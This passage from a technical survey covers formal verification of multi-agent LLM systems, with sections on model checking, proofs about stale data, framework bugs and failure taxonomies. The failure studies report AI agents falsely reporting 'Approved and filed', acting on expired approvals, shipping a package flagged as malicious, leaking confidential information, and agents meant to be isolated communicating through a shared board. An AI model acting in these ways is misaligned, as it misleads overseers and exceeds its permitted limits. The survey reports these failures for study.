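This construction works only if each component has an identity, such as a number, that determines its neighbours. For identical components without identities, Esparza reports that an algorithm can decide whether any of them ever reaches an unsafe state, but the time and memory it needs depend on how they communicate. If they share a variable protected by a lock, as the two executors do, the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the program. If one component can broadcast to all the others, the running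 time can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Liveness is harder still, and Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues report in *Decidability in Parameterized Verification* that it is undecidable with broadcasts.

Some designs have a cutoff, meaning that a property that holds for systems with up to a certain number of components also holds for all larger ones. Bloem and colleagues give cutoffs between 2 and 5, depending on the property, for components that pass a single token around a ring. A company could pass the right to use the budget around a ring of executors and check only a few small rings. But the token must carry no data. If it also carried the remaining budget, the design would belong to a class for which the general problem is undecidable.

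A proof about one design can avoid the problem. The invariant *S* + *R* ≤ 100 from the previous section does not contain the number of executors, so its proof holds for any number of them. The code can also cap the number of agents at, say, twenty, which makes the family finite.

### Agreement when a machine may crash

Suppose the company keeps its budget record on three servers, so that payments can continue if one crashes. The servers must agree on which executor's claim came first. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee such an agreement if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one server may crash. More exactly, no protocol has all three of these properties:

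- no two servers decide differently;
- each of two outcomes is possible;
- in every run with at most one crash, the working servers eventually decide.

Servers cannot tell whether another server has crashed or is only slow. A state is open if both outcomes are still possible. The proof first shows that some starting state is open. If none were, one could list the starting states so that neighbours differ in only one server's input, and somewhere in the list a state that always leads to outcome A would be next to one that always leads to B. If the server whose input differs crashed immediately, the others could not tell the two states apart, yet would have to decide differently. The proof then shows that from any open state, the network can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some others, and still leave the state open. Otherwise the outcome would at some point depend on a single server's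 next step, and if that server crashed, the others could never safely decide. Repeating this step with the oldest waiting message each time produces a run in which every message arrives and no server ever decides.

The theorem rules out guaranteed progress, but a protocol can still guarantee that servers never disagree. Paxos and Raft, which many databases use, guarantee this but may stall when timing is bad. The budget rule is therefore safe on three servers. "Every claim eventually gets an answer" requires a further assumption, such as message delays eventually staying below some limit. Alternatively, the servers can make random choices and reach a decision with probability 1. If a single database holds the budget record, the theorem does not apply, but payments stop when that database crashes.

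### The number of states

Even a finite system may have too many states to search. The algorithm that Clarke, Emerson and Sistla present in *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* takes time proportional to the size of the specification and to the size of the graph of all states and steps. The work per state is small, but the number of states multiplies with every component. Suppose each executor can be at any of 10 points in its program, and each bill has one of five statuses: proposed, rejected, approved, claimed or paid. A checker that handled a million states a second would need the following times:

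| Executors | Bills | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10² × 5¹⁰ ≈ 980 million | 16 minutes |
| 5 | 10 | 10⁵ × 5¹⁰ ≈ 980 billion | 11 days |
| 2 | 20 | 10² × 5²⁰ ≈ 9.5 quadrillion | 300 years |

These are upper limits, since many of the combinations can never occur. A better formal model can also reduce the number of combinations. If all bills have the same amount, the checker only has to record how many bills have each status, so 20 bills have 10,626 possible arrangements instead of 95 trillion. Someone has to justify that simplification, and it fails if the amounts matter.

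A program with *m* bits of memory has at most 2*ᵐ* states, and Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right needs on the order of 2*ᵐ* steps for some programs with about *m* bits of memory. Such a program runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict, so if the checker finishes too early, its verdict is wrong. The proof doesn't rely on any unproven assumption about which problems are hard. Programs like this seldom arise by accident. Among 2.2 million short random programs, Pérez-Acle found that 1.6% performed the forbidden action, and a test run of 128 steps caught all of these. But someone who wants to defeat a checker can write such a program deliberately, which is a concern when outsiders can influence the code an agent writes.

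### Liveness when the model may output anything

The claim that every bill is eventually paid can fail even if nothing crashes, no queue fills up and the system has few states. The formal model includes a run in which the code sends the planner an invoice for 30 and the planner proposes to pay "thirty". The code rejects the proposal as malformed and requests another, and this repeats forever. Both of the company's rules hold throughout. Giving every component a fair share of running time would not rule out this run, because all of them already keep running.

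One way to restore the claim is a fairness assumption about the planner: if the code asks about an invoice infinitely often, the planner returns a well-formed proposal infinitely often. With □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually", this is

- □◇*ask* → □◇*valid*.

Suppose the code keeps requesting proposals until it gets a valid one. It must eventually get one, because otherwise it would make infinitely many requests, and the assumption guarantees a valid proposal in that case. If the approver and the bank also eventually respond, and no executor waits forever, each invoice ends in a payment or a recorded refusal. Clarke and colleagues show how to include fairness in their algorithm, so a model checker can test a claim of this kind.

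A retry assumption uses probabilities instead. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability at least *p* > 0, whatever happened before. The probability of *k* failures in a row is then at most (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*, which approaches zero as *k* grows. With *p* = 0.9, the probability of five failures in a row is at most 1 in 100,000. But a model that misreads a badly scanned invoice may misread it every time, in which case *p* is zero for that invoice.

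The evidence for either assumption has to come from testing the model, and a new version may need new tests.

The company can instead prove the weaker claim that every invoice eventually gets a well-formed proposal or reaches a person, provided the code passes an invoice to a person after five malformed proposals and cuts off calls that take too long. This holds whatever the planner returns, because the number of remaining attempts falls from five to zero. However, the claim also holds if the planner never produces a usable proposal and people do all the work.

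Concordat makes a still weaker guarantee, that from every state of a protocol some continuation reaches a final state. Such a claim needs no assumption about the model. *Proving Possibility Properties* notes that linear-time temporal logic, which describes one run at a time, cannot express that something is always possible.

### Correctness of meaning

No formula over the payment system's variables expresses "the company owes this money". Two situations can have the same value for every variable (the text of the invoice, the proposal, the approval and the budget) even though the supplier delivered the goods in only one of them. Any formula over the variables has the same truth value in both situations, so it cannot distinguish them. More computing power would not change this, because the missing information is not in the state. Adding delivery records to the state would help only as far as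 the records are accurate, as with the supplier register.

A summary raises a different problem, because the code has both the document and the summary. To prove that summaries are true, someone would have to define "true summary" as a relation between two strings of text. Code can enforce a simple rule, such as requiring every number in the summary to occur in the document. But "the supplier owes the company 30" satisfies this rule even if the document states that the company owes the supplier 30. Similarly, code can check that a plan stays within budget and uses only permitted tools, but whether the plan is good depends on its consequences and on what people want. A second language model can judge the summary or the plan, but as with Codex's reviewer, a proof about the code does not show that the model's verdict is correct.

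### Do these theorems show that advanced AI cannot be verified?

Several recent papers draw much broader conclusions from results like these. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. But only some questions about the behaviour of a system that can run arbitrary programs are undecidable. The proof that spending in the payment system stays within 100 would hold even if the planner were a universal computer, because the proof concerns the function that the planner's proposals must pass through.

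*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) is about systems that rewrite themselves. Its central corollary is that even if a system is known to be safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after its next modification. The paper's example contradicts this. In that example, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and the modification removes every answer except the one for input 0. No program is safe afterwards, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The decision problem in the underlying theorem is undecidable here only because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program was safe to begin with, which the corollary takes as known. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that exhaustive search can verify any one fixed finite system, and that the result may not apply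 if the system can choose only from a small set of permitted modifications. These exceptions cover much of what engineers would want to verify.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues from computational complexity. It proves that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, and concludes that the check could take longer than the age of the universe. But coNP-completeness does not imply exponential running time. Unlike the undecidability results above, even the weaker conclusion that no fast check exists depends on P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast algorithm.

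Yao also claims that safe policies have "measure zero", meaning that randomly chosen network parameters would have zero probability of producing one. In a proof sketch, Yao argues that the boundary between safe and unsafe parameters is infinitely thin, but a thin boundary can enclose a large safe region. In an experiment that Yao presents as support, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold, whereas none would be expected if safe policies had measure zero. The experiment used simpler policies than the networks in the theorem. If the payment function enforces the budget limit, every setting of the planner's parameters satisfies the budget rule.

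### Designing systems that can be verified

The main reply to such papers is that undecidability concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers can choose which programs to build. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with components that have a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. In the simplest design, a judge function checks each model output and replaces any it rejects with a default known to be acceptable. The payment function does the same when it refuses a payment. Every output of the combined system then satisfies the judge function, provided the model always finishes. Melo and colleagues point out that an agent that calls a model in a loop can lose this guarantee, and that limiting the number of steps restores it.

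The published version has a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), but halting alone does not make alignment decidable. For example, a program could, on input *n*, run *Q* for *n* steps and misbehave only if *Q* has finished by then. It would halt on every input, but whether it ever misbehaves would be undecidable. The inputs must also have a maximum length, as they do in the preprint's main example, and a network with *L*-bit inputs may then require 2*ᴸ* checks. The preprint states that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned. It also identifies the judge function as the main practical difficulty. For the budget rule this function is one line of arithmetic, but no one knows how to write it for "acts in the company's interest".

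The reply works well for coordination code, which people design in advance, but less well when an agent writes new programs while the system runs, because the gatekeeper then faces arbitrary programs. The company can accept only programs in a restricted language, but this rejects some useful ones. Pérez-Acle measured this loss on small finite models, using a check that accepts a model only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. The check never accepted an unsafe model, but the share of safe ones it accepted fell from 71.9% with three states to 47.3% with five. The company can also run each program in a sandbox that blocks forbidden actions as the program attempts them. Pérez-Acle proves that, in the worst case, an advance check that is always right cannot be much faster than running the program in such a sandbox for its whole time limit.

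## Machine-checked designs and code for agent systems

Most machine-checked work on agent systems concerns designs. Checking a design can reveal mistakes before anyone writes code, but few projects have also proved that their code follows the design.

### Checked designs

*Specifying a multimodal AI orchestrator in TLA+ before implementation* (Petru, 2026) describes a service that produces images, video and other content by calling several AI models and search engines. The TLA+ specification represents each model as a component that may return any of a fixed set of outcomes, such as success or timeout. The checker explored about 58,000 states of the server's design and 30,000 of the user interface's, and found three serious errors. A video task could return to "idle" while it was still running, which started a duplicate. Internal storage identifiers could reach an outside model. With the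 retry limit set to three, a finished video could silently disappear, and the user would still pay for it. Checking only limits of one and two would have missed this last error.

AI coding agents then wrote the program from the specification. Petru reports three months of operation without a logic failure but gives no refinement proof, so the evidence that the code follows the design is that the developers have noticed no failures. Outsiders cannot check the specification because it is not public.

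*µACP* (Mallick and Chebolu, 2026) combines model checking with machine-checked proof. The protocol it describes is for agents on small devices and has only four kinds of message: ping, tell, ask and observe. The researchers used TLA+ to check systems of three to seven agents whose network could lose or duplicate messages. The checker searched millions of states and found no run in which an agent exceeded its limits on memory, bandwidth, processing or energy. It also confirmed that messages eventually arrive, provided that network delays eventually stay below some limit. By the researchers' formula, each additional agent multiplies the number of states by 1.8, so a system of twenty agents would have about 6.6 billion states.

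Mallick and Chebolu used the proof checker Coq, now called Rocq, to prove that allowances never become negative. The argument resembles the one for the budget rule, since an agent may send a message only if its remaining allowance is large enough. They also proved that agents using µACP to agree on a value never choose different values, even if some of them crash. The proofs do not cover agents that lie, and the TLA+ model omits the contents of messages.

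AgentVerify represents the orchestration code as a finite-state machine. Engineers write temporal-logic rules in separate groups for memory, tool calls, skills and human approval, so they can change one group without rechecking the others. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and rated 12, including AgentVerify, as having a high risk of bias. They gave this rating to early work that had narrow tests, made unquantified claims of effectiveness, or used a language model as the judge. The rating concerns the evidence that AgentVerify works in practice and does not imply an error in its logic. The reviewers separately graded the certainty of each of the field's nine main claims and gave seven the lowest grade.

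Another tool in the review, AgentProof, extracts the workflow graph from programs written in four popular agent frameworks. It found structural defects in about a quarter of 18 workflows, and more than half failed a rule requiring human approval. The check takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes, but the graph must be fixed in advance. For plans that agents make as they go, Dantas and colleagues found no study that applied model checking to realistic long tasks, which can involve hundreds of actions. The verified systems they reviewed handled 5 to 30 actions.

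### Message formats and permissions

Agents from different developers increasingly communicate through shared protocols. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 such protocols and found that MCP and A2A ensure that a message is well-formed, but not that sender and receiver interpret it the same way. If one agent asks another to "book a flight to Springfield", the protocol delivers a valid request but has no built-in step for asking which Springfield. The researchers compared the protocols' designs and did not prove properties of any implementation.

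A schema, the formal description of a message's fields, can require a payment request to contain a payee and a number, and code can check this for every message. But if the amount is 30 and the schema has no currency field, the planner may send an amount in dollars and the executor may pay it in euros. Adding the field solves that problem but not others, such as whether the 30 includes tax. Designers of older agent languages, including KQML and FIPA-ACL, tried to define the meaning of messages formally, in terms of agents' beliefs and intentions. Yuan and colleagues report that these languages depended on hand-built vocabularies and were often too rigid for open-ended use. In current systems, the meaning of a request has to be defined in prompts and application code.

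Rules for whether a well-formed request may proceed are easier to formalize. VeriGuard, one of the systems that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, generates a policy for an agent, proves that the policy meets its specification, and uses it to check the agent's actions at run time. Amazon's Cedar is a general language for such policies. Its developers wrote a model of the decision procedure in Lean and proved, among other things, that it refuses any request that no policy permits, and that a policy forbidding a request overrides any that permit it. Customers use a separate engine written in Rust. The developers compare this engine with the Lean model on large numbers of random inputs, which is strong testing but not a refinement proof. Amazon now also offers Cedar policies in its AgentCore service to check agents' tool calls.

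A correct engine can still enforce a bad policy or apply a good one to outdated data. Cedar evaluates each request using the information supplied with it and keeps no running total, so it would not prevent the earlier race, in which one executor relied on an outdated total.

### Decisions based on old data

Language models make this problem worse because they may take seconds or minutes between reading data and acting on it. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, by the independent researcher Sajjad Khan, contains the most extensive proofs about this problem. Khan divides each agent operation into three phases. The agent reads some shared values and the list of available tools, generates its output, and writes its results to the shared store in one indivisible step.

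In Khan's constructed example, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and begins to draft a flight booking. While it is drafting, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books a flight for the 14th, although no component has failed. Khan calls this a stale generation. Formally, it occurs when operations *i* and *j* belong to different agents, *i* reads an item *c* that *j* writes, and:

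- read(*i*) < write(*j*) < write(*i*), where these are the times of the two operations' read and write phases;
- the value of *c* that *i* read differs from the value that *j* wrote.

The race between the two executors fits this definition, with the budget total as *c*. Giving each agent a consistent copy of the data when it starts does not prevent such a race. A model checker found a counterexample with two agents and one shared item, in which an agent's copy was accurate at first but out of date by the time the agent wrote.

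Khan defines three further faults. In a causal cascade, the system cancels one operation but keeps another that relied on its result. In tool-effect reordering, an agent requests actions in one order and they take effect in another. A phantom tool is one that an agent has planned to use but that disappears before the call. Five levels of guarantee exclude these faults one by one:

| Level | Additional fault excluded | Mechanism | Most realistic test |
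|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None | Live agents |
| L1 | Stale generation | Locks, or a check before writing | Live agents |
| L2 | Causal cascade | Cancel everything that relied on a cancelled result | Replayed sessions from real models |
| L3 | Tool-effect reordering | Release effects in the order requested | LangGraph with real model requests and simulated tools |
| L4 | Phantom tool | Keep the tool definition that the agent read | Simulated schedules |

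The order is a matter of convenience, and Khan notes that 23 others would be equally valid. The faults closely resemble ones studied in database research, but the machine-checked proofs that particular mechanisms prevent them are new.

### Proofs that reach the code

The proofs required Verus, a proof tool for Rust, to verify 274 individual statements, called obligations. Twenty-four of them concern programs that search a log for the four faults. For three of the faults, the program reports a problem exactly when the log satisfies the formal definition. The program for the fourth fault, a cascade, may also report one when an agent has only read an initial value that no logged operation wrote.

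Another 40 obligations concern three designs for L1. The first locks data before an agent reads it. The second, serializable snapshot isolation, lets agents work freely but rejects an operation if anything it read has changed by the time it finishes. Khan proved that both designs always prevent stale generations. The third skips the final check for operations that write nothing, so its proof assumes that every operation writes something. This assumption failed in a test with a support-ticket workflow. An agent read a ticket and passed on its conclusion without writing to the shared store, and the ticket then changed. With this design, stale generations occurred in 3 of 100 sessions, compared with 33 without protection.

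For L1, Khan also linked the designs to working Rust code through 84 refinement obligations, so if a design excludes stale generations, the code does too. For snapshot isolation, the function that decides whether to accept an operation in the running program is itself verified.

The trusted computing base includes Verus, its solver and its standard library, and two assumptions about how the proof represents text as numbers. It also includes three unproved assumptions about the lock that prevents two threads from changing the store at once. The refinement proofs depend on this lock because they consider one operation at a time. Khan states the lock assumptions for the lock in Rust's standard library, but elsewhere describes the running code as using a lock from the parking_lot library. If that description is right, someone would have to justify the assumptions for that lock too.

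The L1 programs, which Khan calls "deployed", are research prototypes that ran in experiments with real language models, not a commercial service. For L2 to L4, Khan verified executable code and then tested separate programs built to the same designs. In 1,000 simulated runs per setting, the unprotected versions always showed the fault and the protected ones never did. For L2, Khan also replayed 600 sessions in which one model wrote a plan, another acted on it, and a third could withdraw it. The third model withdrew 120 plans, and the L2 program cancelled the dependent work every time. The design guarantees this, so the result mainly confirms that the program worked. The withdrawal rate varied by model, from 0% to 44.5%.

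### The assumption that generation is deterministic

Khan's formal model assumes that what an agent has read determines its output. Real language models can give different answers to the same input, even with settings meant to remove randomness. Khan points out that the proofs don't rely on the model's assumption. They cover every recorded history, whatever values the agents wrote, much as a nondeterministic choice covers every possible planner.

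The assumption matters when someone interprets an alarm. A stale generation in the log shows that an agent worked from an old value, but the agent might have made the same decision with the current one. To test how often the decision changes, Khan gave models the same task twice, once with the old value and once with the new one. In a controlled test where the model assigned a priority to a ticket, the decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. It rarely changed when both values called for the same priority, so random variation does not explain most of the changes.

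In logs from the earlier experiments, the effect of old data depended on the agent's job. Reviewers reached a different conclusion in all 43 cases, engineers in 18 of 33, and editors in none of 100. The editors were writing new text and barely used what they had read. A language model judged whether the conclusions differed, and a person who checked 60 of its verdicts agreed with 59. In the editing workflow, old data had changed the decision in only 43 of 143 alarms. A system that cancelled work after every alarm would have discarded many results that were fine.

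### What prevention costs

Preventing stale generations uses extra tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, when an agent has to repeat its work. Khan measured the token cost in 1,800 sessions with two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Snapshot isolation cost about the same as no protection, although comparing matched sessions showed an increase of about 8% in one of three workflows. Locking also added little in two workflows, but in the support-ticket workflow it raised the cost to 1.6 times the unprotected level with GPT-4o and about 2.2 times with Claude.

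These figures make protection look cheaper than it may be. In the editing workflow, both mechanisms discarded the reviewer's work in every session, so the company would have paid about the same for less. A further experiment with GPT-4o-mini counted the cost of repeating rejected work. Up to 16 agents competed for the same data, and the extra cost of snapshot isolation was close to

- 108% × the share of attempts rejected.

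Each rejection led to roughly one additional generation. The system used about 15% more tokens when the check rejected 14% of attempts, and about twice as many when it rejected 93%, the highest rate tested. Locking added almost no tokens in this experiment, but agents had to wait for each other.

### Faults in existing frameworks

Khan also reproduced related faults in widely used software. LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows, has a component called ToolNode that runs the tools a model requests. If the model requests several at once, ToolNode starts them together, and each takes effect when it finishes. Khan asked models to set up a database in five steps, ending with enabling live traffic. The simulated tools had different running times, and in some runs the last step finished first and sent traffic to a database that did not yet exist.

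GPT-4o-mini requested several steps at once in all 30 of its runs, and their effects occurred in the wrong order in 22. Llama 3.2 did so in 3 of 30, with 2 in the wrong order, while Claude Haiku 4.5 always requested one step at a time. Changing the model can therefore introduce or remove the fault without any change to the code. The fault is not visible in the conversation log, because ToolNode lists the results in the order of the requests. When Khan replaced ToolNode with a version that waits for each tool to finish before starting the next, the order was correct in all 33 cases. The 22 failures depend on the running times Khan chose, and there were none when the times were equal, so they do not show how often the fault happens elsewhere.

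A user's bug report described the other LangGraph fault. In deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, a to-do list appeared while the agent was working and vanished when it finished. A later step had written an empty value to the list, and by default LangGraph keeps only the last value written. The developers fixed this with a reducer, a function that combines new values with existing ones. Khan reproduced the loss, confirmed that the reducer prevented it, and proved in Verus that a reducer that appends every contribution never loses one. That proof concerns a small model of LangGraph's update rule, not deer-flow's Python code. It also does not cover the fix's later conflict with another component, which declared the same list with a different type.

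Letta, a system that lets agents share memory, loses updates in a similar way. In six rounds, Khan had four agents each add a step to a shared plan at the same time, and 18 of the 24 additions disappeared. Letta's documentation warns about this and advises giving each agent its own section.

### How often the faults occur

The deer-flow bug and the lost updates in Letta are not stale generations as Khan defines them, and Khan found no deployed framework in which one had occurred. LangGraph and Letta refresh the shared data when a model starts generating, which removes most of the opportunity for a stale generation. Khan also searched 1,242 publicly available recorded runs from seven agent systems. The software could convert 600 of them into the required format. None of the 600 contained a stale generation, but few had agents reading and writing shared data in a way that would have allowed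 one.

The fault can be common where agents share data in this way. Khan built six workflows modelled on published examples and ran each 100 times. Stale generations occurred in 90 runs of the one workflow with a shared workspace and in none of the 500 runs of the other five. Lost updates are harder to count. LangGraph reports an error when two steps write the same item at the same moment, and Khan found 34 outside projects on GitHub whose discussions mention it. But LangGraph gives no error when a later step overwrites what an earlier one wrote, as in deer-flow, so those losses can't be found by searching for an error message. The proofs hold however often the faults occur, and measuring how often they do would require logs of reads and writes from systems in everyday use.

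## Observed failures and controlled experiments in multi-agent coordination

Proofs about coordination code matter more if that code causes many of the failures that users see. Researchers have studied this by labelling the logs of failed runs and by classifying bugs in the software that runs agents. In both kinds of record, most failures have causes other than coordination code. But the records come mainly from systems in which agents rarely compete for the same data. Coordination fails much more often in experiments that force agents to compete for it.

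### Failures in recorded runs

The best-known classification is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They built it from runs of seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. Six annotators read the logs without fixed categories and refined their definitions until their labels closely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (this measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1). The taxonomy has 14 kinds of failure in three categories: specification issues, misalignment between agents, and task verification (faulty checking of the result).

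The table below divides MAST's failure shares by whether verified coordination code could prevent each of the 14 kinds of failure. Some kinds could reasonably go in a neighbouring column.

| MAST category | Share of failures | Preventable | Partly preventable | Not preventable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.8% | 0.5% | 30.3% | 11.0% |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | 2.3% | 0% | 34.6% |
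| Task verification | 21.3% | 0% | 14.6% | 6.7% |
| All | 100% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 52.3% |

The preventable failures are agents acting outside their role and conversations restarting without reason. Code can prevent the first by giving each role only its own tools, and the second by keeping track of the conversation's state.

The most common failure, at 17.1%, is repeating steps that are already finished. It is only partly preventable, because code can stop an agent after five repeats but cannot make it do something more useful. Runs that end too early (7.8%) and missing or incomplete checks (6.8%) are also only partly preventable. Code can keep a run from finishing until the tests have run, but it can't determine whether they test the right things.

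The three largest items in the last column are failures of learned components: agents whose actions do not match their own reasoning (14.0%), agents that fail to ask for information they need (11.7%) and agents that disobey the task description (11.0%).

MAST's runs used models of the time, such as GPT-4o, and newer models may fail in different proportions. The shares also don't reflect how much damage each failure caused. One double payment may matter far more to a company than ten repeated steps.

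### Agents that work for different organizations

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), a study with much newer models, found several failures that coordination code could prevent. It examined more than 2,500 runs in which each agent acted for a different person or organization and had its own private files. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The study describes 20 kinds of failure in four categories but makes no claims about how often they occur.

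Code cannot prevent most failures of discovery and delegation. Agents contacted others mainly when the task description named the documents that the others held, even though a directory of agents was always available. Code can provide the directory, but the agent has to judge whether to ask. Code can, however, limit another failure in this category, in which agents kept sending each other the same queries and never submitted anything.

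Many failures in the second category, grounding and consistency, are preventable. Lead agents often submitted the final result while requests to other agents were still open, and this became more common as teams grew. A few lines of code can enforce the safety property "no submission while a request is open". The code then needs a rule for agents that never reply, because it cannot distinguish a slow agent from a stopped one. In other runs, two parties filed contradictory records, which code can detect only if the facts are in structured fields rather than free text.

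The third category, verification failures, is partly preventable. No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Checks happened only where the protocol required them, for example by automatically comparing two numerical results. Coordination code can require more checks, but a proof would not show that those checks are good.

A check in code could prevent only some of the failures in the fourth category, conduct. Some agents acted on approvals that had expired. One reported "Approved and filed" although no approval record existed. In a software release, a security agent marked a package as malicious and told the release agent to block it, but the release agent shipped it. A release function that reads the approval record itself, as the payment function does, would prevent all three failures. It would not stop a buyer's agent from revealing its spending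 limit to a seller, which also happened repeatedly.

Scores based on outcomes can hide such failures. In one dispute over a service outage, both agents filed the same settlement of $24,000 and passed all ten outcome checks, but the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause.

### Bugs in agent frameworks

Logs of failed runs mix the behaviour of models with the behaviour of code. Bug reports give a clearer picture of the code alone. Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, classified 409 fixed bugs in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents, five frameworks that developers use to build agent systems. Three of their categories are close to the properties in the earlier sections:

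- concurrency faults: 6 bugs (1.5%)
- faults in orchestration, such as routing, termination and the choice of the next agent: 16 bugs (3.9%)
- mismanaged state or resources: 17 bugs (4.2%)

Concurrency and orchestration faults together account for fewer than one bug in ten. In one concurrency fault, AutoGen did not wait for a write to finish before starting the next, so writes arrived in the wrong order. In an orchestration fault, also in AutoGen, the workflow manager tracked loops incorrectly, and the run ended before any agent had started. Model checking is well suited to finding both kinds of error. Most of the other bugs were ordinary programming mistakes, incompatible software packages and wrong documentation. Proofs can rule out some of the programming mistakes, but methods that take less effort, such as type checking and tests, often find them.

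In *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026) found concurrency problems in 5.7% of 1,000 sampled bug reports from four of the same frameworks. In 1.7% of the reports, the system hung without an error message. An earlier study of deep-learning frameworks had lower figures for both, at 3.3% and 0.3%. Zhang and colleagues' figure for concurrency problems was also lower, at 1.5%, partly because Zhu and colleagues included reports in which users had misunderstood how the framework handles concurrency, as well as reports without a confirmed fix. Zhang and colleagues counted any error message as a crash, so their figure for crashes was 54%, compared with 5.5% for Zhu and colleagues. Small differences between categories in these studies therefore mean little.

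A further 11.7% of the bugs in Zhang and colleagues' collection came from mismatches between a framework and the models it calls. AutoGen, for instance, sent several system messages to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which responded only to the last one. A proof about AutoGen's code would probably have relied on the environment assumption that the model handles these messages correctly, so it would not have revealed the bug.

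In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other during an evaluation communicated through a shared message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A proof that assumed they were isolated would not have applied to the system that was running.

### Why the records contain few races

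Many systems keep agents from using the same data at the same time. According to *CoAgent* (2026), current systems run one agent at a time, give each agent its own part of the data, or give each a separate copy and merge the copies at the end. Benchmarks built on such systems will record few races. In Khan's test of six workflows, every stale generation came from the only workflow with a shared workspace.

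Other studies miss races because of the material they select. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers only runs in which agents discussed a question over several rounds and reached a wrong answer. Bug studies that require a confirmed fix tend to miss errors that appear only under rare timing, because developers find them hard to reproduce. A race can also look like another kind of failure in a log. When a later step erased the to-do list in deer-flow, someone reading the conversation could easily have concluded that the model had failed to keep track of its tasks.

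Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures attributed to poor communication are failures of concurrency control. In their main example, one coding agent writes a program that calls a function while another agent renames the function, which is a stale generation in Khan's sense. *A Comprehensive Study of Implementation Bugs in Multi-modal Agents* (2026) describes a similar bug in agents that act on an outdated snapshot of their environment.

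The argument is convincing for such cases, but Yang and colleagues overextend it by attributing all of MAST's misalignment category, 36.9% of failures, to stale reads and inconsistent state. In over two thirds of that category, agents do not ask for information or do not act on their own reasoning, and either can happen when agents take turns. Yang and colleagues have better evidence from comparisons of systems with and without a particular mechanism. In CAID, a system of coding agents, giving each agent a separate working copy and checking the results when merging them raised the success rate from 55.5% to 63.3%. A single agent reached 57.2%, so multiple agents did better than one only when the system kept their work separate.

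### Deadlocks in a controlled test

The dining philosophers problem, which goes back to Edsger Dijkstra in 1965, is the standard illustration of deadlock. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same time, nobody can eat.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested five language models on the dining philosophers problem. In each run, copies of one model filled all five seats and acted simultaneously without communicating. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of its runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%, with the other three models in between. A program that chose its actions at random deadlocked in 13%. Copies of the same model tend to reason alike and so reach for the fork on the same side, which random choice makes less likely.

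The rules of the interaction affected deadlock more than the choice of model did. When the instructions told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left, Gemini did not deadlock in any of 20 runs. Three rounds of discussion before each action also eliminated deadlock, but with a single round the deadlock rate was still 87%.

The philosophers could put a fork down again, so the agents could in principle have resolved the standoffs that the test counts as deadlocks. The test also counts runs that reached the limit of 30 steps as deadlocks. Gemini's deadlock rate fell to 10% with ten philosophers, perhaps only because a standoff then requires all ten forks to be taken at once. Even 20 runs without a deadlock are compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. If code enforced the order of picking up forks, the standoff would be impossible, whatever the models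 chose.

### TraceFix: designing and repairing protocols

In *TraceFix*, a language model designs the protocol before the agents start work, and a model checker searches it for mistakes. Xia and colleagues tested this on 48 tasks from 16 settings, including software development, medical consultations and semiconductor manufacturing. Each setting has an easy, a medium and a hard version, with three to seven agents. The task descriptions list the participants and what they share, but not the order in which agents should take locks or exchange messages.

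The process has four stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the description and lists the agents, the locks and other shared resources, and the message channels, with the types of message allowed on each. A program checks that the list is consistent.
2. The model writes a program for each agent in PlusCal, a notation that resembles ordinary code and translates automatically into TLA+.
3. The model checker tests that no two agents hold the same lock, that the system cannot deadlock, that no agent finishes while holding a lock, and that no messages remain when all agents have finished.
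4. If the checker finds a violation, Claude receives the counterexample and repairs the agents' programs. The checker then runs again.

All 48 protocols eventually passed. The first attempt was often enough for the easy tasks but rarely for the hard ones:

| Difficulty | Passed at the first attempt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 of 16 | 87.5% |
| Medium | 12 of 16 | 75.0% |
| Hard | 4 of 16 | 25.0% |
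| All | 30 of 48 | 62.5% |

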